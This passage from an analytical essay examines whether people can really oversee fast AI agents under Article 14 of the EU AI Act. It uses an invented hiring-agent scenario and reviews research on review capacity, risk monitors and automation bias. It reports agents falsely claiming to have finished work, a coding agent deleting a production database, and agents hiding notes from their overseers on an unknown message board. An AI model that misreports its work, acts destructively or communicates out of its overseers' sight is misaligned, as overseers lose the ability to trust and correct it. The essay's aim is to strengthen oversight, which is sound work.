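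The halt itself takes as long as the slowest subagent needs to respond. Parallel work also leaves less time to intervene. If ten subagents processed applications at once, the run would last 24 minutes instead of four hours, and a recruiter who still needed twenty minutes to stop it would spare 200 applicants instead of 1,100.

### More cases than two people can review

Overseers also need enough time to review every output. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) writes this condition as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs in a period, L is the reviewer time each output needs, and C is the reviewer time available. When V × L exceeds C, the coverage ratio C/(V × L) falls below one, and reviewers must either skip some outputs or spend less time on each.

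For the hiring run, the calculation looks like this:

| What reviewers check | Cases per hour | Time per case | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 3,000 | 30 seconds | 25 |
| Every outcome | 300 | 3 minutes | 15 |

These minimum figures assume no breaks and no difficult cases. The two recruiters can check 40 outcomes an hour between them, or 160 of the 1,200 (13%) in four hours. If they checked all 1,200 in that time, they would have 24 seconds for each.

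Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions, and nobody knows exactly how quickly review gets worse as time runs short. The best evidence he cites comes from patent offices. When a promotion reduces the hours an examiner has for each application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

Twenty-five reviewers could read every action and still prevent very little unless the orchestrator waited for them. A reviewer who starts reading an action as soon as it appears in the log finishes 30 seconds later, and by then the orchestrator has performed another 25 actions.

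Adding staff may not help for long, either. Naito calculates that if the review load grows by 30% a year, doubling a fixed review capacity postpones overload by only 2.6 years. He is writing about patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone can submit material and AI makes submitting easier. An employer that accepts applications from the public faces much the same problem.

### What users of coding agents do

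The best data on how people supervise agents come from software development, and mostly from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a period when the agent asked for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions switched to full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 did so in over 40%.

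Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.) Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence that users catch dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

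Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the prompts that ask for their permission, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with these prompts switched off. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are harmless. But in a study of 1,053 paid testers, the organisers replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

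Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automatic check the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers also worked in a test environment and may have cared less than they would about their own projects. Lower stakes alone would not explain why they did worse as sessions went on, although those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) partly blame the design of agents, which leaves users to pursue their own task while supervising the agent. The two recruiters have an advantage because supervision is their only job during the run. But if they had to approve every message, each would face 600 prompts. If they caught only 5% of the roughly 115 applications with serious errors, they would approve about 109 of them.

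### Eleven seconds of warning

Software might help by warning people before anything goes wrong. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) built a monitor for sequences of steps that look harmless individually, such as reading a confidential file, summarising it and emailing the summary outside the company. It tracks the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. The monitor uses these to assign one of five risk levels, the last of which is a violation.

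The researchers ran an agent on 40 simulated tasks, several times each, and used 285 of the runs to estimate how likely it was to move from each risk level to every other at the next step. Multiplying a table of these probabilities by itself gives the chance of a violation within a given number of steps. In communication tasks, an agent at the second-lowest level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. The monitor raises an alarm when the chance passes a threshold.

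On 72 further runs, it flagged 36 of 38 violations (94.7%), on average 3.7 steps ahead, and gave false alarms on four of the 34 safe runs (11.8%). That lead is about 11 seconds if the agent takes three seconds per step, and 4.4 seconds at the speed of the hiring run.

A person already at the screen might hit a pause button within 11 seconds, but only as a reflex. After the alarm alerts them, they still have to understand the problem, decide what to do and halt the agent in the time left. Halting alone can take up to 35 seconds in OpenAI's Control Room. If each of the agent's steps took ten minutes, the same monitor would give 37 minutes of warning, which a person could use to intervene.

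The detection rate is also less impressive than it looks, because in this dataset the monitor was no better at telling safe runs from unsafe ones than the type of task was. Across all 357 runs, violations occurred in all 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but in only six of the 157 runs on technical tasks. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run before the agent started would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%), with false alarms on 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%).

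Dhodapkar and Pishori also acknowledge that their method could not detect what an email contained, so some of the violations may have been messages properly cleaned of personal data. A monitor with this limitation could flag most of the hiring run, because the orchestrator reads personal data and then sends an email for every applicant.

### Slowing the agent, or only its effects

No rule can shorten the time a train needs to stop, as Perez observes, but a speed limit can keep the brakes adequate. The employer could likewise slow the orchestrator to the recruiters' pace. At 40 outcomes an hour, the run would take 30 hours, or about four working days, instead of four hours. Reid and colleagues suggest making this automatic. The organisation would set a maximum load per reviewer, and when the load exceeded it, the system would have to add delays, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

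Critics reply that close supervision defeats the purpose of having an agent. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* gives the example of a research-group leader whose agent handles dozens of emails and other items an hour. If she had to approve every action, she would lose the time she hoped to save. The argument is weaker for the employer, because the software would still do the extracting, scoring and drafting, and applicants who expected to wait a week would hardly mind hearing on Thursday instead of Monday.

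An easier option is to keep the agent's speed and delay its effects. The orchestrator could finish all 1,200 applications in four hours and hold every message until the next morning. This would add a day's wait, but the time to intervene in each application would grow from 4.8 seconds to several hours. The recruiters still couldn't read every case, but they would have time to sample outcomes and compare groups.

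The coding agent took nine seconds to destroy PocketOS's database and its backups, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The company's founder described the deletion as a single call to the cloud provider's interface, Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports, so there was no series of deletions to interrupt. Railway later introduced a 48-hour delay, which would give a person time to stop such a deletion.

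Either kind of delay would fit easily within Article 14, since both make the overseer's powers more effective and the Act gives nobody a right to run a system at a particular speed. But delay does harm in some tasks, such as prioritising emergency calls, where an agent can't hold its results until morning.

### Holding only the consequential actions

Several large companies have settled on asking people about only some of an agent's actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agent Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Microsoft has argued in a US government consultation that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers.

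A simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) provides some support for this. The simulated reviewer judges 25 actions perfectly, then becomes less reliable with each further one. Sending 64% of actions to this reviewer let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending all of them let 57% through. Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumption about fatigue, and Anthropic's testers, unlike the simulated reviewer, missed about five in six dangerous commands even when fresh. The simulation is therefore a reason to avoid trivial requests, but it doesn't show what share of actions a real reviewer should get.

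How much work this saves depends on the task. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions its models took for outside developers were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. In the hiring run, one action in ten sends an email. Holding only those actions cuts the number of reviewers needed from 25 to 15, which is still far more than two.

The employer would therefore also have to choose which outcomes to review. Suppose the recruiters review only applicants who score within five points of the 120-point threshold, and 150 applicants fall in that band. Reviewing them takes seven and a half of the recruiters' eight combined hours. They would see the woman with 119 points, but not an applicant who scored 70 because the extraction tool had dropped a page of his CV.

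An automatic risk score might be better at selecting which actions a person should review. In *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission forum, Sirkkavaara (2026) proposes scoring every action and sending only the riskiest to a person. Another participant objected that nobody regulates banks by reviewing every keystroke. Sirkkavaara, who develops such a tool, replied that banks do score every transaction and have people review a small fraction. But a bank can correct its scoring because it usually finds out later which payments were fraudulent. An employer seldom learns that it rejected the wrong applicant, so it has less information for correcting its scores.

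False alarms would also take up the recruiters' time. If a monitor for hiring errors had the same error rates as SafetyDrift, it would flag about 109 of the 115 faulty applications and 128 of the 1,085 sound ones. Reviewing all 237 would take nearly twelve hours, but the recruiters have only eight hours.

Article 14(3) ties oversight measures to risk, so selective review can be lawful if the provider can justify the selection and the recruiters can still stop the whole run. Article 22 of the GDPR would still cover the unreviewed rejections, however carefully a recruiter checked the other 150 cases.

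### Stopping first and calling a person afterwards

When a person would have only seconds to intervene, the software has to stop itself. In the hiring run, a simple program could compare each result with the threshold the recruiters had approved and pause the run at the first mismatch. It would catch the inverted threshold before the first message went out, and the recruiter could then take as long as she needed to investigate.

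*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* calls such triggers escalation conditions and argues that they are still human oversight, because a person sets them before the agent starts. Claude Code's automatic check works similarly. It blocks risky actions one at a time, and the agent then looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent returns to asking for manual approval.

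The main weakness is that a trigger catches only what its designers anticipated. The comparison with the threshold would not catch the low scores for foreign degrees, because those rejections follow the rule. Even Anthropic's more flexible check let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the company's own test, as the software developer Simon Willison points out. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. False stops also waste time and, for a trading agent, can lose money.

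Article 14 leaves room for automatic stops because it allows built-in measures and, as *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reads it, does not require a person to be present. But an automatic stop cannot replace effective oversight by people. A provider relying on one would probably have to show that the faults it misses are minor or slow enough for a person to catch. The foreign-degree problem might pass that test if the employer held its messages overnight, but would be hard to defend if the orchestrator sent them immediately.

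### Fast tasks and slow ones

An agent's speed is a poor guide to whether a person can intervene, because the window closes only when the effect becomes final. The same agent can fall on either side of the line:

| Task | Time available | Can a person prevent the effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring agent emails each result at once | 4.8 seconds after a suspicious CV score | No, for that applicant |
| Hiring agent holds its messages overnight | Several hours | Yes, in the cases someone checks |
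| Coding agent permanently deletes a database | Nine seconds at most | No |
| Coding agent proposes a change for a colleague to approve | Until the colleague approves it | Yes |

Many ordinary uses resemble the last row. Anthropic describes one customer, the robotics company Nuro, that has agents work on research code overnight. The agents may take thousands of steps while everyone is asleep, but the finished changes wait for engineers to review them in the morning. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when necessary, but goes back to reviewing items one by one when the work affects other teams.

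For tasks like these, the law's assumption about time holds as long as reviewers have enough hours and look in the right place. The OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face attack had been leaving one another notes for months on a message board that the company's employees didn't know about, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI had time to intervene, but it was closely monitoring only what it considered its highest-risk work.

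## Whether the overseer can understand the output and catch errors

Suppose the employer holds all 1,200 messages overnight to give the recruiters time to review them. One recruiter opens the file of an applicant the orchestrator has marked for rejection. She sees a CV score of 48, a score of 55 for the written answers, a total of 103 and a draft email. The total is below 120, so the rejection follows the rule, but she still has to work out whether 48 was a fair score.

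Article 14(4) assumes that the overseer can understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to detect anomalies (point a), stay aware of automation bias (point b), and interpret the output correctly (point c). Unlike the assumptions about stopping the system, these are mostly about people, and researchers have tested many of them.

### The output, the path and the reasons

The output is the score and the rejection. The path is the series of actions that led to them, including which file the orchestrator opened and what text the extraction tool returned. The reasons are whatever in the CV made the scoring model produce 48 instead of 68.

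An overseer can understand one of these and still miss a fault in another. If the extraction tool dropped the second page of the CV, the recruiter can see the fault in the path, because a two-page document became one page of text. If the scoring model marks down foreign degrees, every action on the path looks normal, and she needs either the reasons or a comparison of many outputs to find the fault. Point (c) mentions only the output, but to judge whether the score of 48 is right, she has to know something about the path or the reasons, or read the CV and score it herself.

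Agents leave several kinds of record that could help her:

| Record | What produces it | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of actions | The software around the model | The path | Long, and blank about what happened inside another company's model |
| Written reasoning | The model, before it answers | Possibly the reasons | May leave out what influenced the answer |
| Final summary | The model, after the work | A claim about the path and the result | May be incomplete or false |

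Of these, only the log doesn't depend on the model's own account. It has 12,000 entries, so it is also the one that two people are least likely to read in full.

### What agents leave out of their summaries

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' final reports with their logs in 5,115 sessions and found that the average report mentioned 9.4% of the actions the agent had carried out. This is not a fault in itself, because a report of every action would be as long as the log. It is more of a problem that about a third of the reports' claims concerned outcomes, such as "all tests pass". Readers most need to check these claims, but they are the hardest to confirm from a log of actions. A thin report was also not much of a warning sign. In sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code, the share of actions left out of the report was only about 1.6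 percentage points higher.

Some agents' reports on their own work are also misleading. In the test scenarios of *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a report that claimed a full review or failed to disclose the gap. Runs with such a false claim were also more likely to miss defects that the researchers had planted. Neither these scenarios nor user complaints show how often this happens in ordinary work, but the complaints show that it happens outside the laboratory. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified user-reported failures and found that 10.3% involved an agent misstating what it had done. One user found that an agent had not properly updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so.

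The recruiters should therefore check any claim in the summary that the orchestrator read every CV in full. Ordinary software could do this by comparing the number of pages in each CV with the amount of text the extraction tool returned.

### Whether written reasoning gives the real reasons

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text faithful if it mentions the factors that influenced the answer. To test this, they add a misleading hint to a question, such as a suggestion that the user believes a particular wrong answer. If the model then gives that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

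*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in earlier tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in as few as 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in as few as 39%. Young tested open-weight models (models that anyone can download). A keyword search found an acknowledgement in the models' thinking text about 87.5% of the time, but in their answers to the user only about 28.6% of the time.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) analysed the same data further. It covers 10,506 cases in which one of 12 models gave the wrong answer the hint suggested. The thinking text and the visible answer diverged in 55.4% of these cases, with rates ranging from 19.6% to 94.7% across models.

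So the recruiter would learn much more from the raw reasoning than from a polished sentence beside the score, such as "limited relevant experience". A provider could also choose a model with a smaller gap between the two. But even the 87.5% figure is probably too optimistic for hiring. A keyword search can count a passing mention as an acknowledgement, and the tests cover only influences that researchers wrote into multiple-choice questions. A scoring model's preference for domestic degrees is learned in training rather than stated in the CV, and it may never appear in the model's reasoning. If the reasoning lists the applicant's foreign degree as a weakness, the recruiter has something to investigate, but she learns very little if the degree isn't mentioned.

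### Experiments with older decision aids

Most of the evidence on automation bias comes from systems that give one recommendation to one person, who then decides. In an experiment that the medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the researchers had simulated but the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

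| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the best group got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. But these figures don't show how the radiologists would have done without a suggestion, so part of the difference may come from the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice.

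*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers examine 20 brain scans both with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way. In this small group, the AI's errors themselves therefore made inexperienced readers less accurate, and expertise protected readers from that effect.

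The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) ran an experiment much closer to the invented hiring run. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports on 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each chose between two applicants twelve times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

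About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality, and the rest received them from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. Those with AI could see how much weight it gave each characteristic. The researchers also warned the last group that relying on its AI might lead them to discriminate.

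The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Without AI, they slightly favoured women. With the fair AI, this preference disappeared, and with the discriminatory AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. This result is awkward for point (a), because these overseers knew the system's relevant limitation and it still affected their choices.

However, participants often overrode the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two steps higher overall, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the conference paper on the same experiment, describes this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. Participants overrode the fair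 AI partly to suit their own preferences. Article 14 warns overseers about automation bias but not about algorithm aversion.

The stakes were only a few euros, and the professionals never met the applicants, so recruiters in a real company may take more care, but they may also be under more pressure to conform. In follow-up interviews, participants put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

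### Green's review of 41 policies

Both kinds of mistake appear in a legal review that predates AI agents. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that officials have discretion to depart from the algorithm. The remaining seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", which they associate with being able to disagree with the algorithm, understanding it and not relying on it too much.

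Green argues that none of these approaches has good evidence behind it. An employer can avoid a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding a person who clicks "approve". Discretion helps only if people use it well, and they often don't. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Green also argues that oversight rules make matters worse by legitimizing faulty algorithms and shifting blame onto the officials who use them.

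Green also cites a study with contrary evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of a child-welfare tool's errors. His definition of oversight is also narrower than Article 14's, since it covers only human judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction. His review therefore gives strong reason to doubt that the recruiters will reliably correct individual scores, but much weaker reason to doubt that they could notice a pattern across the scores and stop the run.

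### People reviewing agents' work

Experiments on agents are newer and smaller. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people in a laboratory each worked on six programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks the agent's code was correct, in another third it had an error that made the automatic checks fail, and in the rest it had a defect that passed the checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

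Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. They had often run tests, but the tests were too general to expose the defect. Time spent was a better sign of success than confidence, since participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

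A recruiter could make the same mistake by checking only that the scores add up and the email has the right name on it. These checks are sensible, but they wouldn't reveal a missing page.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a Microsoft agent that looks things up on the web, each with twelve technology workers. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. Most often, the agent had failed to find the youth price and used an estimate instead, and only half of the affected participants noticed the estimate.

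The second study examined how people check a finished answer. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers as wrong when the screen showed the process as a flowchart, compared with 65% when it listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the two displays, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But the result suggests that understanding the process in outline can make people less likely to look for a mistake in one of its steps.

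Neither experiment resembles a day of supervising a hiring run. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) objects that much of the empirical research on oversight consists of controlled studies of artificial verification tasks. Participants in such studies also expect some answers to be wrong, which probably makes them more careful than a recruiter who has seen hundreds of sound rejections in a row.

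### Eleven errors out of 115

These detection rates matter for the hiring run, in which about 115 of the 1,200 applications contain a serious error under the earlier assumptions. The two recruiters can review 160 outcomes in four hours, or 13%. If they choose them at random and catch 70% of the errors they see, the number they find is:

115 errors × 13% reviewed × 70% caught ≈ 11

The other 104 errors go through. The 70% is an assumption, and a generous one compared with the 39% in the coding experiment, so it is worth seeing how much depends on it:

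| Outcomes reviewed | Errors caught among those reviewed | Errors found, of 115 |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 39% | 6 |
| 13% | 70% | 11 |
| 13% | 100% | 15 |
| 50% | 70% | 40 |
| 100% | 70% | 80 |

Perfect reviewers would find only four or five more errors than good ones, because most of the errors are in files that nobody opens. The recruiters could instead skim all 1,200 outcomes in the same time, at 24 seconds each. They would then need to catch only about 9% of all the errors to find 11. Skimming would probably be better for finding missing pages and worse for finding unfair scores, because judging a score requires reading the CV properly.

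The recruiters may do better than this calculation suggests, because if many errors have a common cause, one discovery can be enough to correct all of them. But the calculation also leaves out the sound outcomes they may wrongly overturn, and about 145 of the 160 they review are sound. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study, the reported figures imply that participants using the standard display rejected two of 24 correct answers. At that rate, the recruiters would wrongly change about 12 sound outcomes while correcting 11 faulty ones. Two cases are far too few to give a reliable rate, but an employer that counts only the errors its reviewers catch will overestimate the benefit of the review.

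Accuracy alone doesn't determine how much review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. Even at the lower share, the recruiters in the hiring run would have to review about 355 applications, more than twice as many as they can manage.

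### The European Data Protection Supervisor's list

Whether the recruiters catch 70% or 39% also depends on their employer. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, lists twelve flawed assumptions about oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Several concern the machine, such as the assumption that it will hand over to a person in unusual cases. These concern human judgement:

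| Flawed assumption | The EDPS's example | What it could mean in the hiring run |
|---|---|---|
| Automation does not influence human judgement | The mammography experiment | The recruiter sees the 48 before she reads the CV |
| Operators have the authority to decide | An advisory group on England's 2020 exam grades had no power to change the algorithm's application | She can report a bad score but not change it |
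| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose treatments less accurately when wrong advice came with simple explanations | A short reason beside the score makes it more persuasive |
| Operators know what to do | Judges and police in the Basque Country lacked training in a tool that predicts domestic violence | Nobody has told her when to override |
| Operators are able to do the task | The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching television before a fatal crash in 2018 | Her attention drifts after two hours of sound rejections |
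| Operators have fitting intentions | Staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme had targets for the number of debt notices | Her manager measures how many files she clears |

The EDPS selected these examples because oversight failed in them, so they show that the assumptions can be false, but not how often. The evidence from another domestic-violence tool, VioGén, is ambiguous. Spanish police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, which the EDPS acknowledges could reflect either justified trust or a lack of independent judgement.

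Not every item on the list is a fair criticism of the AI Act, because Article 26 requires the deployer to provide the overseer's competence, training and authority rather than assuming them. The last row of the table is harder to answer, because neither Article 14 nor Article 26 mentions the overseer's incentives. A well-trained recruiter with full authority could still approve everything because her bonus depends on speed. A regulator might read the duty to give overseers "the necessary support" as forbidding such a bonus, but the wording doesn't clearly forbid it.

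### Skills that fade with use

This section has so far treated the recruiters' ability as constant. Mitchell and colleagues argue that it declines, partly because of the work of overseeing agents. They build on a 1983 paper in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation, that people are left to handle the cases the machine cannot but lose the practice they need to do so.

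The same argument can be made about the hiring run. A recruiter learns to judge CVs by reading them, comparing candidates and finding out who does well in the job. When the orchestrator takes over the scoring, she mostly sees finished scores with fluent explanations. With less practice, she finds it harder to tell a fair 48 from an unfair one, and she relies more on whether the explanation sounds right. The agent's design adds to the problem, because she receives a large volume of text and repeated requests for approval.

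Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to evaluate and train AI systems. If a tired overseer approves whatever reads smoothly, training can reward confident summaries and simplified plans, which are easier to approve without thinking. This unintentionally makes the next version of the agent harder to oversee.

Mitchell and colleagues' position paper relies mostly on indirect evidence from older automation, studies of people who write essays with chatbots, and developers' own accounts of losing concentration. None of the work they describe tracks overseers of agents over months and measures how many errors they catch. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people with more experience of using agents were neither better nor clearly worse at fixing silent defects. The experiment had 36 participants and no follow-up, so this result is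 far from conclusive. The feedback loop is a possibility, as Mitchell and colleagues present it, and depends on how developers use approvals.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. The worry about lost practice still seems sound, and an employer can address it fairly easily. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* compares overseers with pilots, who must regularly fly without the autopilot. The recruiters could likewise score twenty CVs a week before seeing the system's scores, which would keep them in practice and let the employer compare the two sets of scores.

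### Better screens and better training

A provider could reply that the recruiters do badly because the tools are bad, and that point (c) already refers to "interpretation tools". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study tested whether a better tool would help. Their new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants used both this display and the standard one.

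People who found an error did so faster with the new display, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, and the reported figures imply that none of the gain came from catching errors. Participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, but rejected two fewer correct ones with the new display. They were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside the requirements contributed to this, because a tick appeared whenever the agent had recorded a requirement as met.

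The study is too small to show that better displays can't help, and saving time is useful when most files go unread. But a display that repeats the agent's account more clearly gives the overseer no independent evidence. Showing the original CV next to the text that the scoring model received would be more useful.

There is more evidence for training. The EDPS cites research in which people who saw a system fail during training showed less automation bias afterwards. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results. All participants saw their results, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

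The effect of seeing a failure may also be short-lived. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a task with a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, but the drop is a reason to repeat the training instead of offering it once.

Knowledge of the work itself seems to matter at least as much. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with agents made no measurable difference. An employer choosing overseers for the hiring run should therefore prefer an experienced recruiter to someone who has only taken a course on AI.

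### Planting errors on purpose

To check whether airport screeners are paying attention, software occasionally inserts the image of a weapon into an X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. The EDPS recommends similar checks for people who oversee automated decisions. Mitchell and colleagues call such planted errors canaries and suggest that an overseer who misses them should get a break, a different task or more training.

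For the hiring run, the main advantage is that the employer could measure the recruiters' catch rate instead of assuming it is 70%. Suppose it plants 20 invented applications with known errors among the 160 that the recruiters review, and they catch 14. The estimate is 70%, but with only 20 tests the true rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 88%. If they catch 140 of 200 over ten such runs, the range narrows to roughly 63% to 76%. The drawback is small, since the recruiters review 20 fewer real applications per run and so find between nine and ten real errors instead of 11.

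Planted errors work only if they resemble real ones. A CV with a missing page is easy to invent, but a score that is slightly too low because of a foreign degree is much harder. An employer that doesn't know about that fault won't plant it. Recruiters may also learn to spot the tests instead of the errors. Mitchell and colleagues add that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could use to judge performance in general. Even so, measuring how often recruiters catch known kinds of error gives much better evidence that oversight is effective than a certificate showing that two recruiters attended a course.

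### A second AI to check the first

Another AI system could review all 1,200 applications and direct the recruiters to the suspicious ones. Some evidence suggests that people and agents notice different things. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a scientist worked with several AI agents and the team recorded its errors and corrections. In two of them, errors that the scientist caught in others' work made up 18% of all corrections, about the same share as the lead agent's. In the other, the scientist's share was 8% and the lead agent's was 25%. The agents often found problems through code and logs, while the scientist checked whether the results made physical sense. The scientist also made mistakes, and once said that the team had collected no data. The lead agent then found the files.

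These are shares of corrected errors, so they don't show how many errors went unnoticed. Likewise, a checker's flags in the hiring run wouldn't show how many errors it missed. If it flagged 80% of the 115 faulty applications, 23 would remain, and the recruiters would be even less likely to open those files because the checker had passed them. If the checker used the same language model as the scoring company, it might well miss the same errors with foreign degrees. The recruiters would also have to understand the limits of two systems instead of one. If the provider builds the checker into the high-risk system, point (a) of Article 14(4) covers both.

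How much extra trust this requires depends on what the checker produces. If it reports that page two of a CV is missing from the extracted text, the recruiter can open the CV and confirm this within seconds. If it reports only that a score has an 83% chance of being unreliable, she has another number she can't interpret. The employer can at least test the checker far more thoroughly than it can test the recruiter, by running thousands of applications with planted errors through the checker before the hiring round begins.

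## Whether one person or company can own the outcome

Suppose the checker flags 30 rejected applicants who have foreign degrees. A recruiter reads their CVs and agrees that the scores are too low. She can hold the 30 rejections, but she can't correct the scores until somebody finds and fixes the problem.

In this invented case, the company behind the language model released a new version the night before. The new version translates foreign degree titles into English when it passes a CV to the scoring model, and it turns the German "Diplom", roughly equivalent to a master's degree, into "diploma". The scoring model had always recognised "Diplom", but it gives a diploma far fewer points than a degree. Each model works as its developer intended, and the error comes from how they interact.

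Under Article 26(2), the recruiter should have competence, training and authority, but the AI Act does not make her answerable for the 30 rejections. In this case, the Act's duties and fines fall on the organisations.

### Four questions about one fault

Owning an outcome can mean having the legal authority to change it, having the technical means to do so, knowing what went wrong, or taking the blame. In a small firm where one manager reads every CV and writes to every applicant, all four belong to the manager. In the hiring run they come apart. Assume that the scoring company also assembled the orchestrator and sold it to the employer under its own name, so that the scoring company is the provider and the employer is the deployer:

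| | Legal authority | Technical means | Knowledge | Likely blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | To halt the run | The stop button | That 30 scores look wrong | High inside the company, because she oversaw the run |
| Employer | To suspend use and change its own hiring decisions | Pausing the orchestrator and correcting the database | Who was rejected, but not why | High, because its name is on the emails |
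| Scoring company | To change the product it sells | Correcting the scoring model and the orchestrator's software | How its model treats a diploma, but not that the wording changed | Some, mainly from regulators |
| Language model company | To change or withdraw its model | Restoring the old version | That it released a new version, but not that anyone uses it for hiring | Little |
| Database host | Over its own service only | Restoring old records | Which records changed | Little |
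| Email service | Over its own service only | Holding unsent messages | Who received what | Little |

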